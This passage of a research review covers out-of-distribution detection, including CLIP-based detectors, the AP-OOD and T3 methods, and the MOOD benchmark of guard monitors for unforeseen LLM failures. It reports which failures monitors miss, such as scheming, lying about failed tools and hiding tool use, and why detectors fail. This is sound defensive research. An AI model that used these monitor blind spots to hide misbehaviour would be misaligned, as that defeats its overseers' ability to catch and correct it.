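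These methods are close to outlier exposure with words instead of pictures, and some are named after it. According to *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Zero-shot OE takes its labels from a dataset unrelated to the known classes, while Textual OE generates words, descriptions or captions. NegLabel picks words from a large corpus by their distance from the known class names. EOE prompts a language model for categories that look like a known class, which is the text equivalent of choosing hard outliers. Zero-shot OE and NegLabel need no training, so their labels work more like a reject class added at test time.

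The labels can also overlap with the known classes, as auxiliary images can. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) added "pet" as an OOD label for a classifier of pet breeds, and detection became much worse. The same happened with food, birds and dogs.

With sensible labels, CLIP does well on unaltered images. In ImageNet tests, it accepted 33% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images on average, compared with 53% for the best detector based on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. But OOD here means only that an image falls outside the operator's list of classes. CLIP learned from a huge collection of web images, which probably included many of the same kinds of things as the OOD test images.

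Lee, Cao and colleagues also found that the detector's AUROC stayed fairly stable when they blurred the images or added most kinds of noise, but was more sensitive to wording. When they replaced the class prompts with synonyms and paraphrases, detection tended to get worse as the new prompts moved further from the originals in CLIP's text space, with a correlation of about −0.42. They describe the text side as vulnerable to malicious changes, but their evidence is that performance varied with the length and vocabulary of the OOD prompts, with no attacker involved. An attacker who can only submit images can't edit the operator's prompts, so for now the sensitivity looks more like a problem for whoever sets up the detector.

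Resilience to image noise also doesn't imply resilience to attack, since random changes mostly cancel out. Fort tested resilience to attack directly with an outlier attack on CLIP. The detector subtracted an image's best similarity to a CIFAR-10 class name from its best similarity to a CIFAR-100 class name, so it had the names of the exact outlier classes it would face. It still had the lowest AUROC of the four detectors under attack.

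In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), PGD at 4/255 cut one CLIP model's classification accuracy from 63.7% to 0.0%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack to only 11.4% and roughly halved accuracy on unaltered images. These attacks didn't target an OOD score, but the score uses the same image vector, and that vector is probably not much harder to change for an OOD image.

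### What is an outlier for a language model?

The definition is easy to apply to a language model trained to do one job. *AP-OOD* counts a text as OOD if its probability density under the training distribution is below some threshold. A recipe, for example, is OOD for a model that summarises news. The difference can also be subtler, as when one summariser trained on BBC articles responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

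Outliers are harder to define for a general-purpose model because its training data may be secret, covers almost every subject, and comes from several phases of training with different purposes. Researchers therefore choose a narrower reference set, such as safe prompts or the conversations used to train a monitor. An outlier can then be an unsafe request, or a kind of misbehaviour missing from the monitor's training data.

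None of the main results below tests a detector against an attacker who searches for text it will accept. *AP-OOD* uses natural datasets, as the original text experiments with outlier exposure did. The other two papers include published attack prompts, but those prompts were written to get past a language model's own safeguards. Results on such prompts are weak evidence of security, because image detectors have looked strong against attacks on the classifier and then failed against attacks on their own score. The numbers measured on images can't stand in for the missing text results, because text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 1/255.

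### Auxiliary text in AP-OOD

For a text generator, the closest measure to output confidence is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its own output a low probability. In *AP-OOD*'s tests on a news summariser, a detector based on perplexity accepted 63% of OOD texts. It did relatively better in translation. According to the paper, this is because an article has many good summaries, so the model is uncertain about its wording even on familiar articles, whereas a source sentence has fewer good translations.

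Distances between hidden features avoid this problem, but a text has one feature vector per token, and detectors usually average these vectors, which can hide an anomaly. For example, if every ID text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has two with features (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both kinds of text average to (0, 0).

*AP-OOD* instead learns a set of directions wⱼ and computes

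d² = Σⱼ ( Σₛ aⱼₛ · wⱼᵀzₛ − μⱼ )²

where zₛ is the feature vector of token s, the weights aⱼₛ are a softmax over β · wⱼᵀzₛ, and μⱼ is the same weighted average over the whole training corpus. Tokens that point along wⱼ therefore count for more. In the example, with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the weighted average is 1.93 for the ID text and 0 for the OOD text, so their squared distances are 0 and 3.7. Setting β to zero gives all tokens equal weight, and with enough directions the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

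The training loss includes a term for auxiliary outliers. The method treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is ID, so the loss is d² for an ID text and −log(1 − exp(−d²)) for an outlier. An outlier with d² = 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, and one with d² = 3 has a loss of 0.05. Only the detector trains on the outliers. The language model stays frozen, so its summaries don't change.

Without outliers, the detector accepted 4.7% of OOD texts given to the summariser, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. With 10,000 outliers from C4, a collection of web text, it accepted 0.1%.

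Translation from English to French was much harder. Using 100,000 outliers cut the average share accepted from 75% to 49%, but the effect varied by type of text. The share fell from 91% to 12% for passages from the Koran and rose from 89% to 96% for legal texts. The right outliers can evidently help a great deal, but here they made the legal texts harder to detect.

### Treating unsafe prompts as unusual ones

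*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD detection to safety. Its detector, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything that differs too much from them. It is meant to catch kinds of harm that nobody has listed in advance.

T3 converts each prompt into three vectors, using a different text-embedding model for each. For each model, it draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's nearest safe neighbours. Two features record whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many balls contain it. Two more measure how many safe prompts fall inside a ball around the new prompt, sized by its neighbours among the other test prompts. As the paper defines them, these last two features depend on the rest of the test batch, so the same prompt could get different scores in different batches.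 A density model fitted to safe prompts combines the twelve features, four from each embedding model, into one score.

The paper reports FPR95, the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, the better-known version of T3 had an FPR95 of 2.0%. The paper calls this a 37-fold improvement on the best baseline, which had 75%, but its results also include a commercial service with 52%. On Civil Comments, that service did slightly better than T3, with 14% compared with 17%.

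The low rates may also be largely due to how the test is built. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the safe ones always came from T3's own corpus of instructions to chatbots. A detector could do well by distinguishing tweets from instructions, whether or not the tweets are offensive. Image detectors can take the same shortcut by learning a dataset's style.

Results on text from more similar sources fit this suspicion. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, and no method did much better than chance. They attribute this to the "safe" half, which contains a lot of toxic text. That explanation is reasonable, but the test also removed the difference in source.

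T3 had the best AUROC on two of six sets of harmful or adversarial prompts. On AdvBench it wrongly flagged 16% to 17% of safe prompts, compared with 67% for the best competitor, but on XSTest it wrongly flagged more than 80%. It also caught most prompts from one published attack that disguises harmful requests as innocent ones, with an AUROC of 98%. T3 can therefore detect some disguised requests, but these figures don't fully support the paper's claim of a generally stronger defence.

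T3's AUROC was also about 98% in each of 14 languages, although it had learned from English prompts. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content looks atypical in any language. But if the safe test prompts were in English, a harmless question in German might look atypical too.

### Monitors for unforeseen failures

The MOOD benchmark includes the missing kind of test. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, study guard models, which read a conversation and judge whether the language model behaved safely. Existing guard models have seen so many safety examples that failures new to them are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then tested whether these guard models caught the excluded failures.

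They also combined each guard model with OOD detectors by adding a weighted OOD score to the guard's score. One detector used perplexity and the other used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's hidden features. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The table gives the percentage of failures caught by monitors built on the model Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of failure | Guard model | With both OOD detectors |
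|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 39.2 |

The detectors helped with the failures that the guard model already partly recognised, but did almost nothing for the three it missed. The paper's own averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they also count unsafe conversations of the kind used in training. Perplexity had trouble with deception about tools because only a few tokens in these conversations are unusual, and averaging over the whole text hides them. *AP-OOD* tries to fix this weakness, though neither paper tests its method on these failures.

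The Mahalanobis detector also raised false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, while the guard with the detector flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. This fix is easy if the operator has anticipated the language. The false alarms also show that a high score on detecting harmful foreign-language text is weak evidence that the detector recognizes harm.

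Larger monitors did better, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 monitor with an OOD detector matched or beat a guard model about 20 times its size that had no detector. All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so a current monitor could catch more.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would make OOD detectors unnecessary. For each type of failure, they trained one guard model on the other six types. They compared it with six guard models, each trained on one of those types, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same on most of the others. The comparison favoured the separate models, because six models with a false alarm rate of 1% each can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. Varied examples of failure may therefore help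 more than the result suggests.
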